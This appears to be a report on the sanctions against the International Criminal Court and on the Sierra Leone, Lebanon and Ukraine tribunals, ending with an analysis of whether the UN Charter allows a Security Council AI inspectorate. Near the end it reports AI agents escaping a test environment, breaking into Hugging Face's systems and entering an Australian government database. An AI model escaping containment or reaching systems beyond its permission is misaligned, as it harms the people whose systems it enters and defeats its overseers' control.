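The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger called the ICC an instrument of neocolonial repression and said they were leaving immediately, which the statute does not provide for. An earlier government of Mali asked the court in 2012 to investigate crimes on its territory, and Mali's duty to help with those cases will outlast its membership.

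Chad is the fourth African country since 2025 to start leaving the International Criminal Court, according to the Parliamentarians for Global Action bulletin *International Justice Update* (2026). Chad made its announcement two weeks after the United States began a campaign against the court. Tajikistan followed in November.

These departures alone cannot end the court. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. The states now leaving contribute very little money, but the court will generally lose its power to try new crimes committed on their territory. Losing Japan, Germany or another large contributor would do much more financial damage, and the court might struggle to survive a break with the Netherlands, which hosts it.

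### Sanctions on the court's officials

The United States has sanctioned ICC officials before. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her colleagues over the Afghanistan investigation. President Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021.

In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which accused the court of illegitimate action against the United States and Israel. Khan was the first person sanctioned under the order. The administration sanctioned four judges in June, two judges and two deputy prosecutors in August, and two more judges in December.

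An American sanctions listing freezes a person's assets in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with that person. Its effect is much wider, because banks elsewhere need access to the American financial system and many refuse customers who might endanger that access. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and to bank accounts in Britain. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, described losing his accounts with American companies and having trouble with banks in Europe.

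The ICC prepared for worse by paying its staff three months' salary in advance in early 2025 and deciding later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. American employees could face penalties at home for working for a superior under sanctions. Some senior staff left.

In mid-July 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, launched a campaign to "dismantle" the International Criminal Court, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). On 18 August the State Department sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye. Ten days later UN human rights experts urged the European Union to activate its Blocking Statute, according to PGA's *International Justice Update* (2026) for August. This law forbids European companies to comply with American sanctions that the EU has listed. It might help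 a Dutch bank justify keeping the court as a customer, but it cannot protect the bank's business in the United States. The EU used the law to defend trade with Iran in 2018, but most large European companies left Iran anyway.

### Sanctions on the court itself

On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury added the ICC itself to its sanctions list. The sanctions freeze any assets the court has in the United States, and American companies and individuals have six months to wind down their business with it, according to *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026).

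The administration objects that the court claims power over Americans and Israelis although neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. It also considers the court politicised. Rubio said that the American people "are not subject to the jurisdiction of this fake ICC" and warned, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." He expected allies to join in.

The court called the sanctions "an attempt to obstruct the course of justice" and an assault on the rule of law. Akane said the court would carry on with its mandate independently and impartially, and appealed to the member states for support.

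Xinhua reported that the Treasury issued four licences with the listing. One allows the transactions needed to keep the court running for 180 days, until 7 April 2027. The others cover information technology services, the court's pension plan and matters concerning its detainees. These exceptions may spare the court an immediate loss of software and protect former staff's pensions, but it is unclear who will process its payroll after April, and the ICC's cash reserves are of little use if banks are afraid to move the money.

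The State Department presented the 180 days as time for member states to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. In effect, the licence sets a deadline for concessions, and Washington can extend the licence if it is satisfied with what the members have conceded.

A court needs little more than offices, interpreters and ordinary software. An AI oversight body would probably also need large amounts of computing power, and American companies supply much of the world's advanced chips and cloud services. If the United States stayed outside it, the same kind of sanctions could stop the body's technical work sooner than they would stop a trial.

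### How the members responded

The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties, the Assembly's executive committee, said it "regrets" the sanctions. In *Regret Is Not a Defence*, Jimenez Martinez (2026) found this response inadequate.

The Bureau moved the Assembly's annual meeting from New York to The Hague. The Assembly usually meets at UN Headquarters in years when it elects judges, but American sanctions covered several officials who needed to attend, some delegations faced visa restrictions, and many civil society organisations could not enter the country. The meeting opened in The Hague on 30 November, and the Bureau cut it from eleven days to eight, according to Jimenez Martinez (2026) in *Governing Under Siege*. The members still elected six new judges.

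By then the court had more opponents. In November three leaders of countries outside the court called for it to lose its power over sitting heads of state. They were Trump, China's president Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, who is under an ICC warrant.

On 7 December the members unanimously approved a contact group of up to eleven states, including the Netherlands, to talk to non-members. Its immediate priority is to get the US sanctions lifted, according to Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). The group must report monthly and cannot make decisions for the members. The Assembly did not adopt American demands to limit the investigation of political and military leaders, and its resolution reaffirmed the Rome Statute, which allows the court to prosecute heads of state.

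The Assembly also criticised reprisals against court staff and condemned calls for members to leave, without naming the United States. According to 中国侨网's *国际刑事法院将与美谈判，力争解除制裁* (2026), which draws on the Japanese agency Kyodo, the members planned to choose the group by 21 December, and the talks were likely to be difficult because Washington had probably asked for a guarantee that the court would never prosecute Americans.

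The members could not give that guarantee by April even if they wanted to. To exempt a class of people from the statute, two thirds of the members would have to adopt an amendment and seven eighths, today 110 states, would have to ratify it. This threshold protects the court's powers from a frightened majority. It also leaves the negotiators with little to offer beyond promises about priorities, which an independent prosecutor need not keep.

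Two lawful concessions are easier: the Security Council could postpone a particular case under Article 16, and the court can narrow its own work. Reuters notes that judges have already closed the part of the Afghanistan investigation that could have looked at American troops. If they had good legal grounds, the decision was proper whatever its effect in Washington, but other governments may conclude that pressure works.

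Kyra Wigard, a law professor at Utrecht University, told Reuters that the answer had to be no if lifting sanctions required dropping an investigation or rewriting the statute. Refusing would protect the court's independence, but the sanctions may then take full effect. Member states would have to keep the court supplied through banks and companies with little business in the United States, or persuade larger ones to take the risk.

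### Could a Council-created court have been attacked in this way?

The United States would have found it legally much harder to freeze the ICTY's assets than the ICC's. The tribunal was part of the UN, and its statute gave it the protection of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the United States joined in 1970. The convention protects UN property from confiscation "and any other form of interference", including by executive action. The ICC has a similar agreement, but it binds only the states that accepted it, and the United States is not one of them.

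UN status gives only partial protection, however. In July 2025 the administration used Executive Order 14203 to sanction Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, although the convention also gives UN experts immunity for their official work. A government willing to breach the convention to sanction one expert might do the same to a tribunal, though freezing a UN organ's assets would be far more serious and would worry states that bank or work with the UN.

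The veto matters more than the immunities. A permanent member that feared a Council-created court could have vetoed its creation or insisted on an exemption for its own citizens. If the danger appeared later, as it did when ICTY prosecutors reviewed NATO's bombing in 2000, the United States could have opposed new terms for the judges or a new prosecutor, or paid its share of the tribunal's budget late. It could not have closed the tribunal alone, since Britain or France could have vetoed the closure.

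Russia's conduct towards the Mechanism comes closest to a test. Russia disliked the institution for years and pursued the dispute through abstentions, drafting objections and finally a vacant post, without needing financial sanctions. A permanent member can use these gentler tools indefinitely. It also has some reason to preserve the Council's authority, because it relies on that authority elsewhere.

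The 188 UN members outside the permanent five have no veto over a Council-created court, and they cannot withdraw from it without leaving the UN. This was a strength of the ICTY against Yugoslavia. It also explains why such a state might prefer a treaty, which it can leave if the body turns out badly.

### Warning signs

Signs of trouble at the Residual Mechanism appeared well before June 2026. Russia had abstained on the prosecutor's appointments for ten years, and in 2024 it commented on almost every paragraph of the renewal text and pressed for a deadline. Then a routine presidential statement failed. Observers of a Council-created body should therefore track which permanent members have stopped voting for it and list the posts and powers that will lapse without a new resolution. A temporary body ought to have a completion timetable, so a request for one is not hostile in itself, but it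 is more serious when a member makes an essential appointment depend on it.

At a treaty-based body, formal notices of withdrawal matter more than speeches. Losing one large contributor, or the host state, matters more than losing several small members. Sanctions on individual officials are a much earlier signal, because they show which banks and suppliers will stop serving the institution under pressure. The ICC had twenty months to find replacements between the first sanctions listing in February 2025 and the listing of the whole court.

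## Courts that combine Council action with agreement

A founder can combine a Security Council resolution with a treaty open to every state. The Council's referrals to the ICC do this by extending the jurisdiction of a court created by treaty. In other cases, founders combined the two methods when they set up the court.

The special courts for Sierra Leone, Lebanon and Ukraine each began with an agreement between an international organisation and the state where the crimes took place. The Security Council requested the agreement for Sierra Leone. It brought the terms of the Lebanon agreement into force when Lebanon's parliament did not ratify them. The Council had no part in the agreement for Ukraine, because Russia could have vetoed any resolution.

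### Sierra Leone: an agreement at the Council's request

Sierra Leone's civil war began in 1991. A peace deal in July 1999 gave the rebels an amnesty, but the fighting resumed. In May 2000 the rebels took some 500 UN peacekeepers hostage. The next month President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah asked the Security Council for a court to try the rebel leaders.

On 14 August 2000 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1315, which asked the Secretary-General to negotiate an agreement with Kabbah's government to create an independent special court (United Nations, *Council Asks Secretary-General, Sierra Leone to Negotiate Agreement*, 2000). Council members were tired of the cost of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals. A court founded by agreement would not be a UN organ, so it would have no automatic claim on the UN's budget.

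Secretary-General Kofi Annan submitted a draft agreement that October in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the establishment of a Special Court* (2000). The Council's members suggested amendments in December, and Annan replied in January with his understanding of their legal effect, according to the document list in the United Nations' *Sierra Leone*. The parties signed on 16 January 2002, seventeen months after the resolution, and Sierra Leone's parliament ratified the agreement that March. By comparison, the Council had finished the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute three months after deciding in principle to create the tribunal.

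Only the UN and Sierra Leone had to consent to the creation of the Special Court for Sierra Leone. The court could try those who bore the greatest responsibility for crimes committed in the country since 30 November 1996, and it had primacy over Sierra Leone's courts. The UN appointed most of the judges and the government appointed the others.

Sierra Leone's government and parliament consented to the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which made it much easier to defend than the ICTY. Defendants still challenged it. One argued that while the ICTY, the ICTR and the ICC could perhaps set aside constitutional rights, the Special Court could not. Prosecutors answered in a filing that the court did not exercise the judicial power of the Republic of Sierra Leone. The court's appeals judges rejected the constitutional challenges in 2004, and Sierra Leone's Supreme Court rejected another in 2005, a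 kind of support that no national court ever gave the ICTY.

Because the court was founded by agreement, other states had no duty to help it. Annan had suggested that the Council consider using Chapter VII to let the court demand that other states hand over suspects, but the Council did not do so.

This mattered most for Charles Taylor, the president of neighbouring Liberia, whom the court indicted in March 2003 for supporting the rebels. Prosecutors made the indictment public in June, while Taylor was at peace talks in Ghana, but Ghana let him fly home. He resigned in August and lived in Nigeria until March 2006, when Liberia's new president asked for his return. For his case, the Council used Chapter VII to supply some of the powers it had left out in 2000. UN peacekeepers could arrest him when he arrived in Liberia only because the Council had authorised it in November 2005. In June 2006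 the Council used Chapter VII again so that the court could try him in The Hague, since a trial in Freetown might have led to unrest.

The court relied on donations because the Council insisted on them, although Annan had warned that a court could not depend on voluntary contributions and had recommended assessed ones. The UN then halved the planned budget for the first three years, from about $114 million to $57 million. Under the agreement, the Secretary-General could not start setting up the court until he had enough cash for its first year of operation and pledges for the next two. Even so, donations fell short by 2004, and the General Assembly had to provide a grant from the UN's regular budget to keep the court running. It made further grants later.

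The court indicted 13 people and convicted nine of them, including Taylor, whom it sentenced to 50 years. Three others died before judgment, and one disappeared. The court closed in December 2013 after Taylor's appeal failed, and a small residual court took over its remaining duties.

### Lebanon: an agreement that parliament did not ratify

A bomb in Beirut killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri and 22 other people on 14 February 2005, according to UN News' *Security Council votes to establish Hariri assassination tribunal*. Many Lebanese suspected Syria, which then had troops in the country. In April the Security Council set up an international commission to investigate. On 13 December the Lebanese government asked the Council for a tribunal "of an international character", according to a United Nations procedural history.

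The Council followed the Sierra Leone model and asked the Secretary-General to negotiate an agreement with Lebanon. The UN and Lebanon signed it in early 2007, but by then Lebanon's government had split. Ministers from Hezbollah and its allies had left the cabinet, President Émile Lahoud considered the remaining cabinet illegitimate, and the speaker of parliament would not call a session to vote on ratification.

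Prime Minister Fouad Siniora told the Council that the opposition was blocking him and asked for a resolution instead, according to Newswatch's *UN tribunal offers hope for justice in Lebanese journalist attacks* (2007). Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon agreed that ratifying the agreement in Lebanon no longer seemed possible, though he would have preferred a settlement among the Lebanese.

On 30 May 2007, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1757 (2007)* under Chapter VII. The resolution included the unratified agreement, with the tribunal's statute attached, as "the annexed document". The document's provisions would enter into force on 10 June unless Lebanon notified the UN before then that it had completed its own legal steps. Lebanon sent no notification, and the UN confirmed that the document had taken effect.

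### Did the Council impose a treaty?

Ten members voted for resolution 1757, one more than it needed to pass. China, Indonesia, Qatar, Russia and South Africa abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Establishment of Special Tribunal to Try Suspects* (2007) reports that some members thought the Council was exceeding its authority and interfering in Lebanese affairs.

None of the five defended the bombing. Qatar told the UN Security Council that it supported a tribunal, but that using Chapter VII went "beyond its designated aim of endorsing the establishment of the tribunal". It pointed out that Article 25 already makes Council resolutions binding on UN members, and it feared how using Chapter VII would affect a divided Lebanon. South Africa objected to bypassing Lebanon's constitutional procedures. Russia argued that one party cannot bring a two-party agreement into force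 by its own decision.

Russia's argument is correct under treaty law, because Lebanon had signed the agreement but not ratified it. But the Council did not need the agreement to be a treaty. Resolution 1757 refers to the "provisions" of a "document", and on the usual reading the Council adopted those provisions as its own, much as it had adopted the ICTY's statute in 1993. Article 25 then bound Lebanon, as it binds every UN member. When the tribunal's appeals judges declined to review the resolution in 2012, they also treated it as the tribunal's legal basis.

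This answers the legal objection better than the political one. Ratification is supposed to let a parliament refuse, and Lebanon's parliament had in effect lost that choice. Supporters could reply that the speaker had blocked a vote the government would probably have won, since a majority of members had signed a petition for the tribunal. That reply depends on who was entitled to speak for Lebanon, and the Council settled that question in Siniora's favour.

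The Council also interpreted Chapter VII more broadly than it had for the former Yugoslavia or Rwanda. It treated one assassination and its consequences as a threat to international peace, and it created a court that would apply Lebanese criminal law to the killers. China and Russia could have vetoed the resolution, but a veto would have been harder to justify than an abstention because Lebanon's prime minister was asking for the resolution.

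### What the resolution did for the Lebanon tribunal

The Security Council used its Chapter VII powers to bring the Special Tribunal for Lebanon into existence, but gave it little power to make states cooperate. Resolution 1757 and its annex required only Lebanon to do so. In 2005 the Council had ordered Syria to cooperate with the commission investigating Hariri's death, but it did not impose a similar duty on Syria towards the tribunal.

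The Lebanese authorities also never arrested any of the men charged over Hariri's death. The tribunal opened near The Hague in March 2009 and eventually charged five men linked to Hezbollah. One died before the verdict, and judges tried the other four in their absence. They convicted Salim Ayyash in August 2020 and acquitted the other three, but appeals judges convicted two of those three in March 2022. All three convicted men received life sentences.

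Lebanon had to pay 49 per cent of the tribunal's costs, and voluntary contributions from other states covered 51 per cent. The resolution, reproduced in Al-Bab's *Security Council resolution 1757*, allowed the Secretary-General to seek donations if Lebanon did not pay its share. In 2011 even a government that depended on Hezbollah's support paid, because its prime minister, Najib Mikati, threatened to resign if it did not.

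The arrangement failed when Lebanon's economy collapsed after 2019. In June 2021 the tribunal had no money for a second trial, over three related attacks, and judges cancelled it less than two weeks before it was due to open. A UN grant kept the appeal in the Hariri case going. The tribunal closed at the end of 2023, after spending several hundred million dollars.

### Ukraine: an agreement outside the UN

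Siegle explains in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* that the ICC cannot try Russia's leaders for aggression over the full-scale invasion of February 2022 because Russia has not joined the Rome Statute. A Council resolution could have filled the gap, but Russia would have vetoed it. An agreement between Ukraine and the UN at the General Assembly's request would have avoided the veto, but it would have needed wide support in the Assembly, and many governments outside Europe were wary of the idea.

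Ukraine turned instead to the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union and had expelled Russia in March 2022. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the organisation's secretary general, Alain Berset, signed the agreement founding the tribunal in Strasbourg on 25 June 2025. Article 1 of the Council of Europe's *Statute of the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* (2025) lets the tribunal try those who bear the greatest responsibility for the crime. The same article bases the tribunal's jurisdiction on Ukraine's jurisdiction over its own territory, so the founders did not need Russia's consent.

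The two signatories could create the tribunal in law, but other states had to fund it. For this they used an "enlarged partial agreement", a Council of Europe arrangement that lets some members and non-members run and pay for a project without every member joining. Council of Europe spokesperson Andrew Cutting told the Kyiv Independent that these agreements had made the tribunal possible.

### Who has joined the Ukraine tribunal

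On 15 May 2026 the representatives of 34 European states, Australia, Costa Rica and the European Union adopted the funding agreement, according to the Council of Europe's *135th Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2026). Twelve Council of Europe members are missing from the list, including Hungary, Serbia and Türkiye. Canada and Japan, which had endorsed the plan earlier, and the United States, a major contributor to the early work, are also missing.

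Adopting the agreement only expressed an intention to join. More than 16 members must complete their domestic procedures before the agreement can enter into force. The members must also find the budget acceptable, and the "major contributors" must agree. Moving to the tribunal's second phase will require a two-thirds majority that includes every major contributor.

The founders thus avoided Russia's veto in the Security Council but gave the largest funders a veto. This second veto is meant to protect governments from an open-ended bill. But one large funder that changes its mind, perhaps to help a peace deal with Moscow, could stop the tribunal from reaching its second phase.

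Ukraine became the tenth state to complete the process when its parliament approved membership by 293 votes on 25 November 2026. The Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026) lists the earlier nine as Britain, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. At least seven more states must complete it. France, Germany and Italy, which with Britain pay the largest shares of the Council of Europe's ordinary budget, are not among the ten.

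The Dutch government agreed in July to host the tribunal's full operations, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). Its agreement with the tribunal cannot take effect until other states have signed ten cooperation agreements and made a minimum number of commitments to protect witnesses, enforce sentences and accept released prisoners. The Council of Europe's *Consequences of the aggression of the Russian Federation against Ukraine* (2026), the draft funding agreement, contains these conditions. They should keep the Netherlands from being left with all the tribunal's witnesses and prisoners, but they are another source of delay.

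Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, hopes that practical work will begin in 2027, according to the broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026). Anton Korynevych, a Ukrainian diplomat who works on the tribunal, told IWPR that it could not hear a first case before 2028. Ukrinform (2026) reported that a Ukrainian delegation was in The Hague on 3 December to try to speed up the launch.

### How the Ukraine tribunal will pay its way

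Full members will pay yearly contributions, normally based on the scale for the Council of Europe's budget. Associate members will contribute voluntarily and gain full rights for any year they pay as much as a member would. Members therefore have a firmer duty to pay than donors to the Sierra Leone court had, but far fewer states share the cost than at the ICTY.

The main funding so far is €10 million from the European Union for an advance team. The tribunal's total cost was still undecided in May 2026, but the Council of Europe expected it to resemble that of other international criminal tribunals (*Frequently asked questions*, 2026). Euronews (2025) reported that European donors were worried about covering the cost without the United States. Serhiy Sobolev, a Ukrainian parliamentarian, has called funding the main obstacle and proposed using frozen Russian assets, according to UNITED24 Media's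 *Ukraine Proposes Frozen Russian Assets to Fund Special Tribunal on War Crimes*. Those assets still belong to Russia, so taking them would start a separate legal dispute.

### Why the Ukraine tribunal cannot try Putin in office

Article 4 of the tribunal's statute provides that holding an official position does not remove a person's criminal responsibility. The statute does not mention personal immunity, which covers serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. Iryna Mudra, deputy head of Zelenskyy's office, said the omission followed extremely difficult negotiations and that sitting leaders would "not escape responsibility", according to European Pravda's *Ukrainian President's Office explains how special tribunal on Russian aggression will work* (2025).

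The Council of Europe explains that the tribunal can try the holders of these three posts only after they leave power or if their immunity is waived, so in practice they will escape trial while they stay in office. Until then the prosecutor can gather evidence, prepare an indictment and publish the charges. Generals and other senior officials don't have this protection. The judges can try them in their absence, and anyone convicted that way who later appears can normally ask for a retrial.

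The tribunal's legal basis helps explain this compromise, since a court that uses Ukraine's jurisdiction may have to respect the same immunities as Ukraine's own courts. Opinio Juris' *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities* (2026) therefore discusses the three officials' immunity under the rules for national courts.

In Sierra Leone, by contrast, appeals judges held in 2004 that Charles Taylor had no immunity, although he was Liberia's president when the court indicted him. They considered the court international, partly because the UN had concluded the agreement on behalf of all its members. The Council of Europe can claim to act for far fewer states. Gianluca Esposito, one of its senior officials, said at a UN event in October 2026 that the tribunal's international legitimacy would depend on how broad and diverse its participation was, according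 to Ukraine's Centre for Journalist Investigations (2026).

Former leaders would have a weaker defence. They could claim functional immunity, which covers official acts even after a person leaves office, but the International Law Commission has now added aggression to its draft list of crimes to which that immunity does not apply. According to Opinio Juris, the claim would therefore probably fail.

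Another difficulty is that the judges cannot convict a leader of aggression without finding that the leader's state committed it, and Russia will not be a party to the case. *A Significant Precedent* (Schophaus, 2026) considers what the tribunal's borrowed jurisdiction means for the *Monetary Gold* principle, under which the ICJ will not decide a case that requires it to rule on the responsibility of an absent state. The ICJ developed the principle for disputes between states, and it may not apply to criminal trials. The statute also requires the judges to take account of the General Assembly's resolutions on Ukraine, in which large majorities condemned Russia's aggression.

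### The three courts compared

| | Sierra Leone | Lebanon | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legality** | Agreement with the UN, ratified by parliament | Council resolution under Chapter VII, using the terms of an unratified agreement | Agreement with the Council of Europe, resting on Ukraine's territorial jurisdiction |
| **Reach** | Only Sierra Leone had to cooperate; the Council helped with Taylor | Only Lebanon had to cooperate, and it arrested nobody | Other states cooperate by agreement; three top officials immune while in office |
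| **Cost** | Donations, with UN grants when they ran short | 49% Lebanon, 51% donations, with a late UN grant | Contributions from members; total undecided |
| **Durability** | Closed in 2013 with its trials finished | Closed in 2023 after cancelling a trial for lack of money | Not yet operating; members can leave |
| **Weakness removed** | Doubt about the Council's power to create a court | A parliament that would not vote | The veto in the Security Council |
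| **Weakness brought in** | No duty on neighbouring states | A disputed founding and a reluctant host | Immunity for leaders and a veto for large funders |

In each case the founders made their agreement with the state where the crimes took place. That state's consent gave the court access to witnesses and crime scenes and a claim to jurisdiction, but it could not secure the arrest of suspects protected by another government or an armed group. The Sierra Leone court was able to try its most important suspect because Nigeria gave him up and the Council had authorised peacekeepers to arrest him. The Council could have helped the Lebanon tribunal in the same way but did not, and Russia can veto any such help for the Ukraine tribunal.

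Consent also affects how easily a court can lose its support. Lebanon could not withdraw from a court founded by resolution, but it could fail to find suspects and run out of money. A member of the Ukraine tribunal's funding agreement can leave at the end of the year if it gives notice before 1 June, which is faster than leaving the ICC. But the drafters exempted the agreement from the Council of Europe's usual three-year trial period to protect the judges' independence. Ending it early would take a recommendation from two thirds of the members voting and a decision by the Committee of Ministers, so no single government could close the tribunal for the others by leaving.

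## Would the Charter allow a Council-created AI oversight body?

Suppose the Security Council adopts a resolution creating an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors may enter any large data centre in any country and find out what the computers there are doing. They may also order the operator to stop a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new AI model. Because the resolution invokes Chapter VII, every UN member must admit the inspectors and enforce their orders. The resolution gives companies no way to challenge an order.

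No court has ruled on a body like this. The best guides are the Tadić decision and the Council's actions since 1995. The table applies the Tadić tests in order, then covers two issues that caused the ICTY less trouble because it applied existing law and was always meant to be temporary.

| Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the peace | Doubtful | The Council has found general threats before, but never in a lawful industry |
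| Article 41 | Passed | The inspectorate uses no armed force, and UN inspectors have worked under Chapter VII before |
| Fairness | Failed, as described | A company cannot challenge an order |
| State sovereignty | Passed | Article 2(7) exempts enforcement measures |
| Existing law | Failed | States have agreed no limit on AI training, and lawyers dispute whether the Council may write one |
| Duration | Doubtful | Chapter VII suits a renewable mandate better than a permanent regulator |

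### Threats that are not wars

The Tadić judges could cite a war that had been going on for years as the threat to the peace. To create an AI inspectorate, the Council would have to find such a threat in a technology, or in something people might do with it. Three resolutions show how far the Council has already moved beyond particular wars in deciding what counts as a threat.

The Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The resolution treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to peace. It required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists shelter and freeze their assets.

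In Resolution 1540, of April 2004, the Security Council made a similar finding about the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution followed the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology abroad. It required states to ban private groups from making or acquiring these weapons, and to control the materials and technology needed to make them.

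In September 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to peace, the first time it had made this finding about a disease. Ebola had killed about 2,600 people by then, and the Council feared unrest in countries that had recently emerged from civil war. Resolution 2177, which more than 130 states co-sponsored, did not invoke Chapter VII. It urged states to help but did not order them to.

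Supporters of an AI inspectorate could cite all three precedents. Resolution 1373 treated a type of conduct with no fixed location as a threat. Resolution 1540 dealt with harm that had mostly not happened yet, from technology that also has peaceful uses. The Ebola outbreak had no hostile government or armed group behind it, and neither would an AI system that escaped its developer's control.

But terrorism was already a crime almost everywhere, no government opposed stopping Ebola, and treaties already restricted the weapons covered by resolution 1540. Training an AI model is legal, and many governments encourage it. The Council has also been cautious about other global dangers. In July 2020 it said that the Covid-19 pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace, a phrase the Charter uses for disputes on which the Council generally makes recommendations. In December 2021 Russia vetoed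 a draft resolution on the security effects of climate change.

Article 39 raises another difficulty, because the Council must determine the "existence" of a threat. A critic could say that the danger from a model nobody has trained does not yet exist. The reply is that Article 1 of the Charter gives the UN the task of preventing threats as well as removing them, and that a threat always concerns future harm. Resolution 1540 supports this reply, but the argument is more convincing when the Council can point to something an AI system has already done.

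The Council has been able to do that since 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Australian case matters more legally because an American company's system had entered another state's government database. Still, the damage was tiny compared with a war or an epidemic.

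The Council could therefore make a fairly strong legal case that a defined danger threatens peace, such as AI agents that attack other countries' computers or models that help people make biological weapons. A finding that AI development as a whole threatens peace would be much more doubtful, since it would cover a hospital's diagnostic software as well as the most advanced models. Judges would probably accept either finding, because the Tadić and Lebanon rulings allow so little review.

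### What the Council has done about AI

The Council has discussed AI for more than three years without making such a finding.

The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). South Korea's president chaired the third in September 2025. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists informal meetings that members also held, including a December 2023 meeting on hate speech and disinformation, organised by Albania and the United Arab Emirates, and an April 2025 meeting on trustworthy AI.

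Security Council Report found that before the 2025 debate, members broadly agreed that AI could threaten international peace if people misused it. They disagreed about whether the Council should act. Some thought it had to follow the technology to prevent threats. Others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums, and Russia did not want the Council to pre-empt talks on autonomous weapons and computer security. At the debate, members also differed over whether to govern AI centrally or through national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

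France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, the first to deal specifically with the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members that the Council "faces an unprecedented threat", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He also called for licensing the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed systems that would let states assess advanced models and verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

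France made the argument closest to an Article 39 finding. It said that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. This is similar to the reasoning behind resolution 1540. The other permanent members did not take it as far:

- **United States:** Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected the pace of progress as a reason for a pause.
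- **Russia:** its deputy ambassador wanted humans to keep control of AI, but wanted each state to decide on the controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service.
- **China:** its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security.
- **United Kingdom:** the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent.

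UN News reports that an informal group of experts on technology, peace and security, set up by the Council, first met on 18 November, and that the Council held an open debate on technology and conflict six days later. At the debate, Secretary-General António Guterres asked members to work towards a multilateral framework for AI risk "backed by credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted them to use a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, both of which belong to the General Assembly's process.

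The Council does not appear to have adopted any resolution on AI by the end of November 2026, though AI had come up in its other work. In September, members were due to adopt a statement on terrorism after tense talks over its language on new technology, according to UN News. Such meetings and statements can help prepare an Article 39 finding, but they do not replace one.

Scholars have written much more about which international institutions AI needs than about the Council's legal powers over it. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, is an exception. It describes the implications of AI for Article 39 as "underdeveloped" and recommends that the Council clarify them. It argues that the Council was built to respond to identifiable actors and conduct that can be attributed to them, whereas AI often involves private companies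 and systems whose workings outsiders cannot easily observe. It suggests adapting the Council's existing tools, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body.

### Inspection under Article 41

If the Council did find a threat, Article 41 would be the easiest test to pass. Under the Tadić reading, UN inspectors who examine computers and issue orders would qualify because they use no armed force. If an operator refused to stop, the national police would have to act, as they had to when arresting suspects for the ICTY.

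The inspectorate would also have a better precedent than the ICTY had. Resolution 687 of April 1991 ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Under the resolution, the Council set up a special commission whose inspectors could enter sites they chose and supervise the destruction of what they found. An AI inspectorate would have similar powers.

The Iraqi case differs because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, lost a war and formally accepted the resolution as a condition of the ceasefire. AI inspectors would enter countries that had attacked nobody and the premises of companies that had broken no law. Under the Tadić reading, this affects only whether a threat exists, since Article 41 does not require the target of a measure to have done anything wrong. A court might read the article more narrowly, as a way to put pressure on a state responsible for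 a threat, and would then find it hard to uphold an inspection regime that applied to everyone.

The remaining objections to the ICTY's creation would have little force against an AI oversight body. The Tadić judges accepted that the Council can create a body with functions it lacks itself, so it would not need to run data centres or employ AI engineers. The judges also left doubts about effectiveness to the Council, and a developer could raise such a doubt by arguing that companies will move their training to hidden sites. If a state called its data centres a domestic matter, the Council could rely on the exception for enforcement measures in Article 2(7).

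But a measure must also "give effect" to a Council decision. The inspectorate would need a rule on what developers may not train, and no such rule exists.

### Can the Council write new law?

The assurance in the United Nations report of 1993 that the Council would not be legislating could not cover an AI inspectorate.

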